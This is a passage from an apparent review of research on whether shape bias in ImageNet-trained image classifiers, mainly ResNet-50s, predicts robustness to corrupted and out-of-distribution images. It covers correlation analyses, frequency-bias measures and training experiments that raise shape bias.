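Gavrikov and Keuper describe an inverted U among the adversarially trained networks, like the rise and fall in ImageNet-R accuracy noted earlier. A rank correlation largely does not capture this pattern. The averages below, calculated from the published accuracies, are for five of the 15 networks, in order of shape bias.

| Perturbation limit | Shape bias | In-distribution (%) | Robustness (%) | Concepts (%) | Under attack (%) |
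|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall size, 0 | 0.21 | 76.1 | 27.4 | 31.2 | 18.9 |
| Overall size, 0.25 | 0.34 | 73.7 | 27.9 | 34.8 | 61.2 |
| Each pixel, 1 | 0.45 | 71.6 | 26.9 | 36.5 | 66.4 |
| Each pixel, 4 | 0.62 | 64.7 | 24.2 | 34.7 | 61.2 |
| Each pixel, 8 | 0.72 | 56.1 | 20.9 | 31.1 | 52.6 |

The inverted U is clear for the concepts group and for adversarial attacks. Both peak at a shape bias of 0.45, and Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that a balance between shape and texture works best for these networks. Of the other two groups, in-distribution accuracy falls throughout, while robustness stays almost level up to a shape bias of about 0.4 and then drops.

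The peak may have little to do with shape, because a larger perturbation budget also makes the training task harder. In the concepts group, accuracy could rise at first because the models rely less on texture, then fall because they learn less overall.

### The concepts correlation and the stylized images

Among the 33 networks without adversarial training, shape bias has a significant positive correlation only with accuracy on the concepts group (0.41). Some correlation is expected because these images lack their usual textures, but it comes mainly from one of the group's three test sets, the stylized images, where the rank correlation is 0.62. The correlations for the ImageNet-R renditions (0.15) and the sketches (0.09) are not significant.

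The stylized images influence the group score so much because it is a simple average and accuracy varies far more on them than on the other sets. Among the 33 networks, accuracy ranges from 30% to 91% on stylized images, but only from 30% to 47% on ImageNet-R and from 19% to 33% on sketches. The two highest stylized scores, both about 91%, belong to networks trained on stylized images, so these images are hardly out of distribution for them.

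The raw results therefore provide little evidence that shape bias helps on renditions or sketches. They mostly show that networks with more shape bias do better on images made by style transfer, the technique used to make the cue-conflict images.

### ImageNet-A, transformers and extra images

On the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, only strongly texture-biased networks improve much. The best network, from the torchvision library, has a shape bias of 0.17 and an accuracy of 16.7%. No network with a shape bias above 0.3 exceeds 4.1% accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that networks may need to rely partly on texture to overcome misleading, possibly shape-related cues in these photographs.

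That explanation is speculative, because clean accuracy could also explain the scores. The networks trained with the ten newer recipes have the ten highest scores on ImageNet-A. They also have the highest clean accuracies, except that a network trained with PixMix augmentation slightly exceeds one of them. Taori and colleagues found that ImageNet-A accuracy rises steeply once clean accuracy passes that of a standard ResNet-50. Texture bias also isn't enough for a good score. The most texture-biased network, trained with the short A3 recipe, has a shape bias of 0.13 but an ImageNet-A accuracy of only 6.4%.

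To check whether their findings depend on the ResNet-50, Gavrikov and Keuper also tested versions of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. These versions, all trained only on ImageNet, came from five lines of research on training, including DeiT and DINO. Gavrikov and Keuper describe the results as in line with those for the ResNet-50s, but they published only plots, without correlation coefficients. The check therefore supports the general pattern but doesn't show how strong it is in transformers.

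The ResNet-50 with extra images from YFCC-100M, a collection of photographs from the website Flickr, is not one of the 48. Its shape bias stayed at 0.21, but its training method limits what this can show about larger datasets. In *Billion-scale semi-supervised learning for image classification*, Yalniz, Jégou and colleagues (2019) labeled the Flickr photographs with a larger network trained on ImageNet. By default, they kept the 16,000 highest-scoring photographs for each of the 1,000 classes, for a total of at most 16 million. They trained the ResNet-50 on this selection and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet, which raised clean accuracy from 76.4% to 79.1%.

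An ImageNet network already recognized the extra photographs, and the last stage of training used ImageNet itself. Both steps could have kept a network's shape bias close to that of an ordinary ImageNet model. The result is good evidence that adding more images of a similar kind does not necessarily raise shape bias, but it may not apply to the much more varied images and captions that CLIP was trained on.

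### Holding clean accuracy fixed

In this collection, differences in clean accuracy can hide a positive link between shape bias and OOD accuracy, because networks with more shape bias tend to have lower clean accuracy, which tends to lower their accuracy on other tests too. Across all 48 networks, the rank correlation is −0.79 between shape bias and clean accuracy, and 0.52 between clean accuracy and ImageNet-R accuracy. If shape bias were related to ImageNet-R accuracy only through clean accuracy, the expected correlation between them would be −0.79 × 0.52, or about −0.41. The observed correlation is −0.01, so the networks with more shape bias do better on ImageNet-R than their clean accuracy would suggest.

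The partial rank correlations below remove the effect of clean accuracy. They are approximate, because the published shape biases have only two decimal places.

| Networks | Test set | Raw correlation with shape bias | Correlation with clean accuracy fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | ImageNet-R | −0.01 | 0.75 |
| All 48 | ImageNet-C | −0.38 | 0.59 |
| 33 without adversarial training | ImageNet-R | 0.15 | 0.75 |
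| 33 without adversarial training | ImageNet-C | 0.09 | 0.81 |

These values support shape bias much more than Gavrikov and Keuper's conclusion does. The results for ImageNet-C are especially interesting because its designers didn't set out to remove texture. The correlations among the 33 networks can't be a side effect of adversarial training.

Gavrikov and Keuper wanted to know whether researchers should train networks to have more shape bias. They argue that, to justify this, a bias should ideally have a consistent and causal relation with every kind of generalization, including accuracy on ordinary images. Shape bias doesn't meet that standard, though they add that it could still be helpful in combination with other properties. The partial correlations instead show whether shape bias improves a prediction when clean accuracy is already known, and in this collection it clearly does.

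The raw correlations also hide differences between training categories. The averages and rank correlations below cover the four categories with more than three networks.

| Category | Average shape bias | Average clean accuracy (%) | Average ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | Correlation of shape bias and ImageNet-R accuracy within the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer recipes (10) | 0.17 | 79.6 | 40.6 | 0.52 |
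| Contrastive learning (6) | 0.26 | 73.6 | 33.3 | 0.93 |
| Augmentation (12) | 0.32 | 75.8 | 40.9 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial training (15) | 0.43 | 69.8 | 37.6 | 0.04 |

In each of the first three categories, networks with more shape bias tend to do better on renditions. Pooling the categories hides this trend, because the contrastive networks have more shape bias on average than the newer recipes but are about 7 points less accurate on ImageNet-R. The correlation for adversarial training is 0.04 because of the rise and fall described above.

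Correlations in the same direction in three categories are better evidence than a single pooled correlation, but the samples are very small. Only the 0.93 is significant by itself, and three of the six contrastive networks are MoCo V3 models trained for 100, 300 and 1,000 epochs. Longer training raised their shape bias, clean accuracy and ImageNet-R accuracy together. The newer recipes cover such a narrow range of shape bias that chance differences between training runs could have changed their order.

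### Two networks with nearly the same shape bias

Two of the augmentation networks have almost equal shape bias but very different robustness. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) describes one of them, Noise Training, which was trained on images with added random noise of the kind used to train image-generating diffusion models. Training lasted 300 epochs instead of the usual 90 because the noise made the task harder.

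The other is the network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, a combination tested in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). DeepAugment passes each training image through a second network that normally compresses or otherwise processes images. As *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) explains, the method damages this second network, for example by reversing the sign of some of its weights, so that it produces distorted copies of the image. The damage varies, so the copies are distorted in different ways.

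| | Noise Training | DeepAugment and AugMix | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 67.22 | 75.80 | 76.15 |
| ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | 44.40 | 59.53 | 41.12 |
| ImageNet-C relative robustness | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | 36.64 | 46.79 | 36.16 |
| ImageNet-Sketch accuracy (%) | 19.99 | 32.62 | 24.09 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 48.27 | 40.40 | 18.39 |

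The network with DeepAugment and AugMix is 15.1 points more accurate than Noise Training on corrupted images. It is only 8.6 points more accurate on clean images, so it keeps a larger share of its accuracy when images are corrupted. On sketches, Noise Training does worse than even the standard network, although sketches contain little except shape. It does better than the network with DeepAugment and AugMix only under attack.

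Shape bias alone therefore doesn't determine robustness, even with the architecture and dataset fixed. One plausible explanation is that training with noise pushes a network toward shape by making fine texture unreliable, but prepares it for only one kind of change. DeepAugment and AugMix expose a network to many kinds. A network also doesn't need a high shape bias to score well on renditions. One trained with NoisyMix, another augmentation method, has a shape bias of 0.32 but reaches 45.8% on ImageNet-R, 1 point below the network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix.

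### The 12 augmentation networks

Noise Training also strongly affects the correlation within its category. The calculations here use Pearson correlations, which show the influence of a single unusual network more clearly than rank correlations do.

Across the 12 augmentation networks, shape bias and ImageNet-R accuracy have a correlation of 0.38. This is not significant for such a small sample. Shape bias has a correlation of −0.54 with clean accuracy, and clean accuracy has one of 0.50 with ImageNet-R accuracy. Putting the three values into the formula for partial correlation gives

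**[0.38 − (−0.54 × 0.50)] / √{[1 − (−0.54)²] · [1 − 0.50²]} ≈ 0.88**

Holding clean accuracy fixed more than doubles the correlation, because shape bias and clean accuracy are negatively correlated in these models. In the earlier example with invented figures, they were positively correlated, and the same correction made the link disappear.

Without Noise Training, the raw correlation for the remaining 11 networks is 0.84, and the partial correlation is still 0.88. The correlation between shape bias and clean accuracy drops to almost zero. Noise Training has high shape bias, very low clean accuracy and poor results on renditions, so including it obscured a strong relation among the other networks. The correction for clean accuracy mostly compensates for this one network.

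A correlation of 0.88 is strong, but it doesn't show that shape bias improves accuracy on renditions, because the augmentation may increase both. In the three networks compared earlier, ImageNet-R accuracy rises in the same order as shape bias, from 41.0% with AugMix to 42.3% with DeepAugment and 46.8% with both. More varied distortions could make texture less useful during training and separately make the network more robust to unfamiliar appearances.

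The 12 networks are also not fully independent. Two use PixMix for different lengths of time, three come from the same project on balancing shape and texture, and two others each use one of the two methods in the DeepAugment and AugMix combination. A significance test would therefore overstate the evidence.

### Do frequency measures predict better?

Besides shape bias, proposed explanations for differences in robustness include measures based on an image's spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry the coarse pattern of light and dark, while high frequencies carry fine detail, including edges and much of the texture.

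Gavrikov and Keuper measured two frequency biases by filtering the validation images. For low-frequency bias, they kept only the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the frequencies, divided accuracy on the blurred images by clean accuracy, and averaged the four ratios. High-frequency bias is the equivalent measure for images with their low frequencies removed. These images look almost blank gray to a person.

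They also retested the critical band, a measure from Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*. The critical band is the range of frequencies at which added noise prevents recognition. Subramanian and colleagues added noise to gray, low-contrast photographs, one narrow frequency band at a time, and tested 14 people and 76 networks. The human critical band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide.

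In that collection, networks with narrower bands had more shape bias. Three properties of the band (its width, its center and the network's peak sensitivity to noise) together accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias and, among adversarially trained networks, 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack. But the 76 networks had many different architectures and training sets. Among the 48 ResNet-50s, Gavrikov and Keuper found that networks with wider bands tended to have more shape bias, with a correlation of +0.62.

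A change in the test may partly explain the reversal. The original test used only about 30 images for each combination of frequency and noise strength. It also couldn't properly evaluate some adversarially trained networks, which do badly on low-contrast images even without noise. Gavrikov and Keuper used all 50,000 validation images and adjusted for each network's accuracy at low contrast. When they ran the original test on their collection, they found no clear relation between the critical band and accuracy except among adversarially trained networks.

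Each cell below gives the rank correlation for all 48 networks, then for the 33 without adversarial training. A dash means the correlation isn't significant.

| Test group | Shape bias | Low-frequency bias | High-frequency bias | Width of critical band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | −0.76 / −0.60 | – / – | 0.65 / 0.40 | −0.72 / −0.57 |
| Robustness | −0.53 / – | – / 0.48 | 0.79 / 0.61 | −0.76 / −0.54 |
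| Concepts | – / 0.41 | 0.29 / 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.59 | −0.31 / – |
| Adversarial attack | 0.47 / – | 0.73 / 0.53 | −0.40 / 0.53 | 0.49 / – |

High-frequency bias is the best predictor of robustness in the table, and among the 33 networks it correlates positively with every test group. This was unexpected, because people hardly use the information in these filtered images. The networks hardly use it either. Most score 0.03 or less, and the highest score is 0.13. The gains level off or reverse once a network uses a little of this information. Among all 48 networks, high-frequency bias correlates negatively with accuracy under attack, because adversarial training removes almost all sensitivity to high frequencies.

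The frequency biases also have a built-in advantage over shape bias as predictors. Each is accuracy on altered images divided by clean accuracy, which makes it a form of relative robustness. Low-frequency bias measures performance on blurred images, and blur is one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. A link between low-frequency bias and performance on ImageNet-C may show only that networks robust to one kind of alteration tend to be robust to similar kinds.

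If the aim is only to predict OOD accuracy, another OOD test works better than most of these measures. Excluding stylized images and adversarial attacks, accuracy on ImageNet-C-bar has an average rank correlation of 0.83 with accuracy on the other test sets, compared with 0.79 for clean accuracy.

Gavrikov and Keuper worry that the benefit of high frequencies might come from frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of frequencies that are enough to identify a class in a particular dataset. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) introduced a faster way to find these shortcuts. The method tests many combinations of frequencies on each class and gradually narrows the search to about 5% of the spectrum. Both CNNs and transformers had learned such shortcuts from ImageNet.

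The shortcuts mostly corresponded to textures. They could support good accuracy on OOD test sets that keep an object's usual texture, but they hindered generalization to renditions. This fits the original argument for shape bias. It also means that a good score on a set such as ImageNet-C may partly reflect a shortcut that still works. But texture shortcuts can't easily explain why high-frequency bias correlates positively with accuracy on the concepts group, where the usual textures are mostly missing.

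### Limits of the comparison

Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge that the similarity of their 15 adversarially trained networks may limit the study. They also say that they can neither prove nor rule out a causal relation from their collection of models. This caution applies even to correlations as strong as the −0.98 among those 15 networks.

The sample is also small, so the study used permutation tests. Those tests don't solve the problem of related networks, and the study reports 72 correlations, from six measures, four test groups and three sets of networks. If none of the relations were real, we would expect three or four to pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. The correlation of 0.41 between shape bias and the concepts group is only moderately above the value needed to pass that threshold, so it deserves less confidence than the strong relation with in-distribution accuracy.

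Finally, all the networks classify ImageNet objects. Shape is a natural cue for recognizing a car or a chair, but Gavrikov and Keuper caution that it may matter less in other tasks, such as identifying melanoma in medical images.

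## Experiments that raise shape bias on purpose

Among the 48 ResNet-50s, networks with more shape bias did better on corrupted images and renditions than expected from their clean accuracy, but their training methods may have raised shape bias and accuracy on these images separately. Experiments that deliberately change the training and compare otherwise similar networks can help show whether shape bias itself is responsible.

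If shape bias itself makes networks robust, raising it should help whichever method raises it, unless the method also does some harm. In symbols,

**change in OOD accuracy = b · (change in shape bias) + other effects of the method**

where b is the benefit of shape bias. A single experiment can't determine b, because nobody knows the size of the other effects. Comparing several methods is more informative. If b is large, methods that raise shape bias a lot should usually improve OOD accuracy too. When a method raises shape bias without improving OOD accuracy, either b is small or the method has harmful effects that cancel the benefit.

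### More shape bias without more robustness

The gains from stylized images could come from the variety of surfaces they add rather than from shape bias. To separate the two, Mummadi and colleagues also trained networks on edge maps, black-and-white images that show only outlines and other edges. Edge maps encourage a network to use shape but don't add any variety of surfaces.

The researchers trained ResNet-18s, which are smaller relatives of the ResNet-50, on about 26,000 images from 20 ImageNet classes. Most of the networks trained on altered images for 75 epochs, then on both altered and ordinary images for another 75. One set of altered images consisted of edge maps redrawn in the style of paintings, which gave them varied surfaces. Another blended these stylized edge maps half and half with the original photographs, which restored some ordinary texture. All the networks had a clean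 accuracy of about 87%, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the results.

The decisions in the table are for 100 cue-conflict images, and the shape biases are calculated from the two counts. The last column is the average over the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

| Altered training images | Shape decisions | Texture decisions | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
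| None | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 71.6 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.6 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps more than tripled shape bias but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 2.7 points. Training on blended images raised shape bias less but gave the best accuracy, 14.3 points above ordinary training and 17 points above training on edge maps. If b is the same for both networks and not negative, the two methods' other effects on accuracy must differ by at least 17 points.

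Mummadi and colleagues describe the edge network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylized photographs. It made more shape decisions (46 versus 34), but its shape bias by the usual formula is lower (0.75 versus 0.94). Across the six networks, accuracy on corrupted images has a rank correlation of −0.14 with the number of shape decisions and +0.26 with shape bias. With so few networks, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The comparisons of the edge network with the ordinary and blended-image networks hold on both measures, so they are the study's best evidence.

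The researchers also measured reliance on shape by cutting photographs into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys the overall shape but keeps the local texture. The network trained on stylized photographs classified 35.6% of these images correctly, and the edge network classified 28.4% correctly. The edge network's lower score suggests that it depended more on the arrangement of an object's parts, as the researchers intended.

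They think robustness improved because the images varied in style while still resembling photographs, and that shape bias was mostly a byproduct. Two other results support this explanation. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings, and the blended images worked best when neither the photograph nor the stylized edge map dominated.

Mummadi and colleagues found the same pattern with 200 classes and with three other architectures. In each case, networks trained on edge maps and then on stylized photographs made more shape decisions than networks trained on stylized photographs alone, but were less accurate on corrupted images. With a ResNet-50, for example, shape decisions rose from 141 to 209 out of 400, while accuracy on corrupted images fell from 78.2% to 72.3%.

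Training with random noise can also raise shape bias with almost no gain in OOD accuracy. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos report in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* that training with diffusion noise, the method used to train the earlier Noise Training network, raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21% to 78%. But the network reaches 78% only when the test images also contain noise.

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
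|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 21 | 56 |
| Noise in training only | 57 | 57 |
| Noise in training and testing | 78 | 43 |

With noise added only during training, shape bias rose by 36 points and OOD accuracy by about 1 point. The OOD figure is the average over the 17 test sets from 2021, which include the cue-conflict images. A gain of 17 points on those images alone would raise that average by 1 point.

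The comparison may understate the benefit of shape bias, because the noise-trained network also has lower clean accuracy, by about 9 points in Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements. Something evidently offset that loss on the OOD sets, perhaps the greater use of shape, or perhaps just the training on noisy images, since several of the sets contain noise or similar distortions.

### Gains on some images and losses on others

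In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila compared 39 augmentations. They trained one ResNet-50 per augmentation on 100 ImageNet classes, using the original images plus an equal number of altered ones. They then measured each model's shape bias and its accuracy on the same 17 OOD sets.

As shape bias increased, accuracy usually rose on the five sets without ordinary textures and fell on the 12 sets of distorted photographs. The rise partly reflects how shape bias is measured, because the cue-conflict images used to measure it are one of the five sets. The fall is harder to reconcile with a general benefit of shape bias. Golpayegani and colleagues show both trends only as fitted curves, without correlation coefficients, so the strength of the trends is unclear.

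The augmentations that improved average OOD accuracy most have no obvious connection to texture. Darkening the images worked best, followed by stretching parts of them and then shifting them sideways. Stretching raised accuracy from 43.0% to 48.7% on the 12 distorted sets, but only from 28.9% to 29.3% on the other five. The researchers suggest that ImageNet photographs mostly show well-lit objects near the center of the picture, from a limited range of angles. If so, these augmentations helped by adding variety that the photographs lack.

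The baseline network had only half as many training images, so part of the improvement over it could come from additional training. Clean accuracy is also uncertain. All seven published values are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each was measured on only 256 images. The margin of error would then be about 4 points, too large to compare the networks reliably at equal clean accuracy.

Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, found a different split between gains and losses. They trained two ResNet-50s on 128 ImageNet classes, half animals and half man-made objects. For one network, they replaced about half of the training images with versions that emphasize shape, such as edge maps. For the other, they replaced about half with versions whose patches were shuffled, which keeps the texture but destroys the overall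 shape. The averages below come from their results on the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

| Corruptions | Shape-trained network (%) | Texture-trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (three types) | 30.0 | 20.1 |
| Snow, frost, fog and brightness | 54.8 | 44.6 |
| Contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression | 55.5 | 50.4 |
| Blur (four types) | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6 | 60.5 |

The shape-trained network did better on 10 corruptions and worse on the four types of blur and on elastic distortion. Qiu and colleagues argue that these distortions change an object's shape more than its texture. Their explanation fits the 2019 network trained on stylized images, which also did poorly on blurred images, although it contradicts the expectation that blur removes texture and leaves a usable outline.

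They also mention that the blurred and distorted images may be more like the texture-trained network's training images. If so, neither cue has to be better in general. A second experiment fits this explanation well. Qiu and colleagues split the alterations in AugMix, which applies random combinations of image alterations, into two groups. They trained one network on images with altered colors and contrast, which should favor shape, and another on images that had been shifted, sheared or rotated, which should favor texture.

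The network trained on images with altered colors and contrast had a slightly higher average accuracy on the corruptions (58.1% compared with 55.4%), but the differences on individual corruptions were much larger. It scored 68.9% on images with reduced contrast, compared with 45.1% for the other network, but only 50.9% on motion blur, compared with 66.9%. Training on altered contrast probably helps with low contrast, and training on shifted images may help with motion blur, which in effect averages many shifted copies of an image. A network trained with both groups of alterations had the highest average, 61.5%, so variety seems to have helped more than favoring one cue. The paper's main text gives no measured shape bias for any of these networks, so it isn't clear how much their shape bias differs.

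How much shape helps also depends on the object. Qiu and colleagues trained some networks on shape information alone and others on texture information alone, then tested them on corrupted images. The shape networks were much more accurate on artifacts (34% compared with 19%), but the texture networks were slightly more accurate on animals (28% compared with 25%). An artifact's shape is closely tied to its function, while many animals have similar shapes but different coats. A link between shape bias and OOD accuracy could therefore change with the mix of classes in a test set.

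On the same 128 classes, Qiu and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that included stylized images. The stylized images raised accuracy from 25.0% to 43.4% on sketches and from 28.9% to 38.4% on ImageNet-R's renditions, while clean accuracy stayed at about 84%. On the new photographs of ImageNet-V2, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Training that should increase the use of shape can therefore help much more when ordinary textures are missing than when they remain. But the researchers caution that the paintings used to make the stylized images resemble some of the art in the test sets, so the gains on sketches and renditions may partly come from training on similar styles.

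### Gains in both

Hermann and colleagues raised shape bias and OOD accuracy together without style transfer. In standard training, a network sees random crops of each image, some covering as little as 8% of it. The researchers suspected that small crops cut off an object's outline and so lead networks to rely on texture. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with color distortion, blur and noise, and then excluded crops smaller than 64% of the image. Each row below adds one change to those above it.

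| Training | Shape bias (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy (%) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| + Color distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 | 9.9 |
| + Blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 | 11.1 |
| + Noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 | 12.6 |
| + Larger crops | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 | 14.5 |
| + More frequent alterations | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 | 15.1 |
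| + Longer training | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 | 14.9 |

Shape bias more than tripled from the first row to the last, and accuracy improved on both OOD sets. But most of the gain on sketches came with color distortion, which raised sketch accuracy by 5.7 points and shape bias by only 6.3. Shape bias then rose another 36 points, while sketch accuracy rose only 2.4. Color distortion may have helped by making the network less dependent on color, which sketches mostly lack.

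The loss of clean accuracy may hide some benefit from the later changes, because the ratio of sketch accuracy to clean accuracy rose at every step, from 0.29 to 0.43. But the ratio hardly changed over the last two steps, while shape bias rose from 48.7% to 62.2%. Both OOD sets also lack ordinary textures, so the results don't show whether the same training would improve accuracy on new photographs.

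A more recent experiment found larger gains on images that keep their ordinary textures. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated how human eyesight matures. The training images start out blurred, with little color or contrast, roughly as a newborn would see them, and gradually approach what a 25-year-old sees.

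The contrast step has the largest effect. It splits an image into its spatial frequencies and removes those whose power is below

**threshold = P · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)**

where P is the power of the strongest frequency in the image, t is the simulated age in months and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The settings β and λ control how much the step removes at first and how quickly the threshold falls. Only the strongest frequencies survive early in training. They mostly carry an object's overall structure, while many of the weaker ones carry texture.

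The main experiments used ResNet-50s and ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 classes. One version of the training raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.70 and also raised clean accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. A second version reached a shape bias of 0.83 and lost about 4 points of clean accuracy. A third, with the strongest emphasis on shape, reached 0.90. (These shape biases are medians over the 16 shape categories, so they aren't exactly comparable with values from other studies.)

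Lu and colleagues tested the second version on 16 types of degraded images. It was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on images with strong noise, blur or weather effects, and three to four times as accurate on images of poor quality, such as heavily compressed ones. The gain on noise is more informative than the gain on blur, because the training included blur but no added noise. In most of the tests, robustness increased with shape bias across the three versions.

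These are the clearest joint gains in any of the experiments, but they too can be explained without shape. When Lu and colleagues applied the parts of the treatment separately, the contrast step alone raised shape bias to 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone, and was also the main source of robustness. This fits a causal link between shape bias and robustness, but it would also fit a network that has learned to ignore weak frequencies, which could make it less sensitive to both texture and noise. Comparing the three versions doesn't separate these explanations, because they simulate four, two and one months of development per epoch, so the most shape-biased version also had the longest exposure to degraded images.

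One of the study's control experiments could have been a better test. Lu and colleagues trained networks with the same levels of blur, contrast and color, but in random order instead of progressing from newborn to adult levels. For most of training, these networks had less shape bias than networks trained in the normal order. If they were also less robust, the mix of training images couldn't be the reason. But the published comparison covers only shape and texture decisions, not accuracy on degraded images.

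Language guidance during training may also raise shape bias and out-of-distribution accuracy together. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested two forms of it on TinyImageNet, a set of small images. Both shifted decisions on cue-conflict images toward shape and made the networks more robust to stylization. However, some gain on stylized images is expected from a shift toward shape, because these images lack their usual textures.

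### Changing shape bias without retraining

A network's shape bias can change a great deal without any change to the network itself. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images before giving them to a large CLIP model. Blurring is a low-pass filter because it removes high frequencies. They also shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged them again, which has a similar effect. They used the same 17 OOD sets as Geirhos and colleagues. The last column shows how much the model's mistakes overlap with people's, beyond the overlap expected by chance.

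| Test images | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Reduced and enlarged | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Blurred | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.37 |

Blurring the images raised the model's shape bias to the human level but lowered its OOD accuracy by 6 points. Both changes probably happened because blur removes fine texture, which the model sometimes uses wrongly but often uses correctly. Stronger blur always raised this model's shape bias further. A standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.8 with blurred images and no additional training.

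The blurred images also made the model's mistakes more like people's. Wolff and colleagues point out that this partly requires lower accuracy, because people average 0.72 on these sets and a model that makes few mistakes can't share many of theirs. Making a model more human-like is therefore a different goal from making it more robust, at least for models already more accurate than people.

This experiment shows that a higher shape bias doesn't guarantee better OOD accuracy, even within one model. It doesn't show whether learning to use shape would help, because the model's learned features didn't change. It may also explain why Imagen had the highest shape bias in Jaini and colleagues' study, 99%. Imagen is an image generator that they turned into a classifier by checking which class name led to the best reconstruction of a picture. They suspected that training with noise had made it rely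 on shape. But their version of Imagen works with 64 × 64 pixel images, and Wolff and colleagues argue that shrinking the images accounts for most of the effect.

Changing the prompts moved CLIP in the opposite direction. With one text description per class, Jaini and colleagues measured a shape bias of 80% and an OOD accuracy of 55%. With 80 descriptions per class, shape bias fell to 57% and OOD accuracy rose to 71%. These results also resolve the uncertainty about CLIP in the earlier comparison of ten models. That comparison used CLIP's shape bias with one description but its OOD accuracy with 80, so the lower of the two correlations given there, 0.13, is the better one.

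Small adjustments to a trained network can change its shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues retrained only the settings that rescale the features in an ordinary ResNet-18, leaving the features themselves fixed. Retraining on stylized images raised the number of shape decisions from 63 to 130 out of 400. Retraining the same settings on blurred images instead raised accuracy on such images from 43.0% to 77.3%. The researchers conclude that ordinary networks already have features for shape and features that survive corruption, but give them little weight.

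Hermann and colleagues found something similar when they trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of an ordinary ResNet-50. The classifier identified the shape category of 66% of cue-conflict images, although the network chose that category for only 16%. Some methods that raise shape bias may therefore change how a network weighs features more than which features it can recognize.

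### Whether the networks became better at recognizing shape

Supporters of the original claim can reasonably object to many of these negative results, because a method can raise the shape-bias score without improving a network's recognition of shapes. The score can rise simply because the network gives fewer texture answers. If such a method fails to improve robustness, we learn little about the value of recognizing shapes.

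Hermann and colleagues trained one network to tell how far an image had been rotated, then trained its final layers to classify objects. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for an ordinary network. But it assigned 14.2% of all cue-conflict images to their shape category, barely more than the ordinary network's 13.5%. Most of the difference in shape bias came from texture answers, which it gave for 29.8% of the images, compared with 48.2% for the ordinary network.

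Adversarial training may be another example. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* found that it raised the standard score more than shape-focused methods did but didn't significantly change preference for shape on a newer test. Training on stylized images may also improve the score more than it improves shape recognition. Lu and colleagues tested networks on scenes, such as forests or cities, whose elements are arranged to form the shape of an object. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of these images, one trained on stylized images in 14.3%, and their own most shape-biased network in 36.2%.

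The reply is convincing for blurred test images, because blurring them can't improve a network's knowledge of shapes. It is less convincing for Mummadi and colleagues' edge network, which classified images by shape four times as often as the ordinary network. Shuffling image patches easily disrupted its predictions, yet it did slightly worse than the ordinary network on corrupted images. Edge maps may still teach a fragile kind of shape recognition, because noise and blur easily destroy thin lines. Golpayegani and colleagues add that edge maps are of little use when something hides part of an object.

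These objections are reasonable, but they replace the original claim with a narrower one, that some ways of recognizing shape make a network robust. Testing the narrower claim requires a measure of shape recognition that doesn't depend on either the cue-conflict score or robustness to corruption. The hidden shapes used by Lu and colleagues come closest to such a measure. Recognition of these shapes rose from 16.4% in the least shape-biased version to 36.2% in the most shape-biased one, and robustness mostly rose in the same order. This gives some support to the idea that recognizing shape helps, although the versions also differed in their exposure to degraded images.

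Joint gains in shape bias and accuracy are also weaker evidence for the claim if the shape-bias score can rise without better shape recognition. Hermann and colleagues' series partly avoids this problem, because the networks assigned a larger share of all cue-conflict images to the shape category at every step, from 11.7% at the start to 38.3% at the end. That share rose by 9 points over the last two steps, but accuracy on sketches, which have almost no cues except shape, did not improve.

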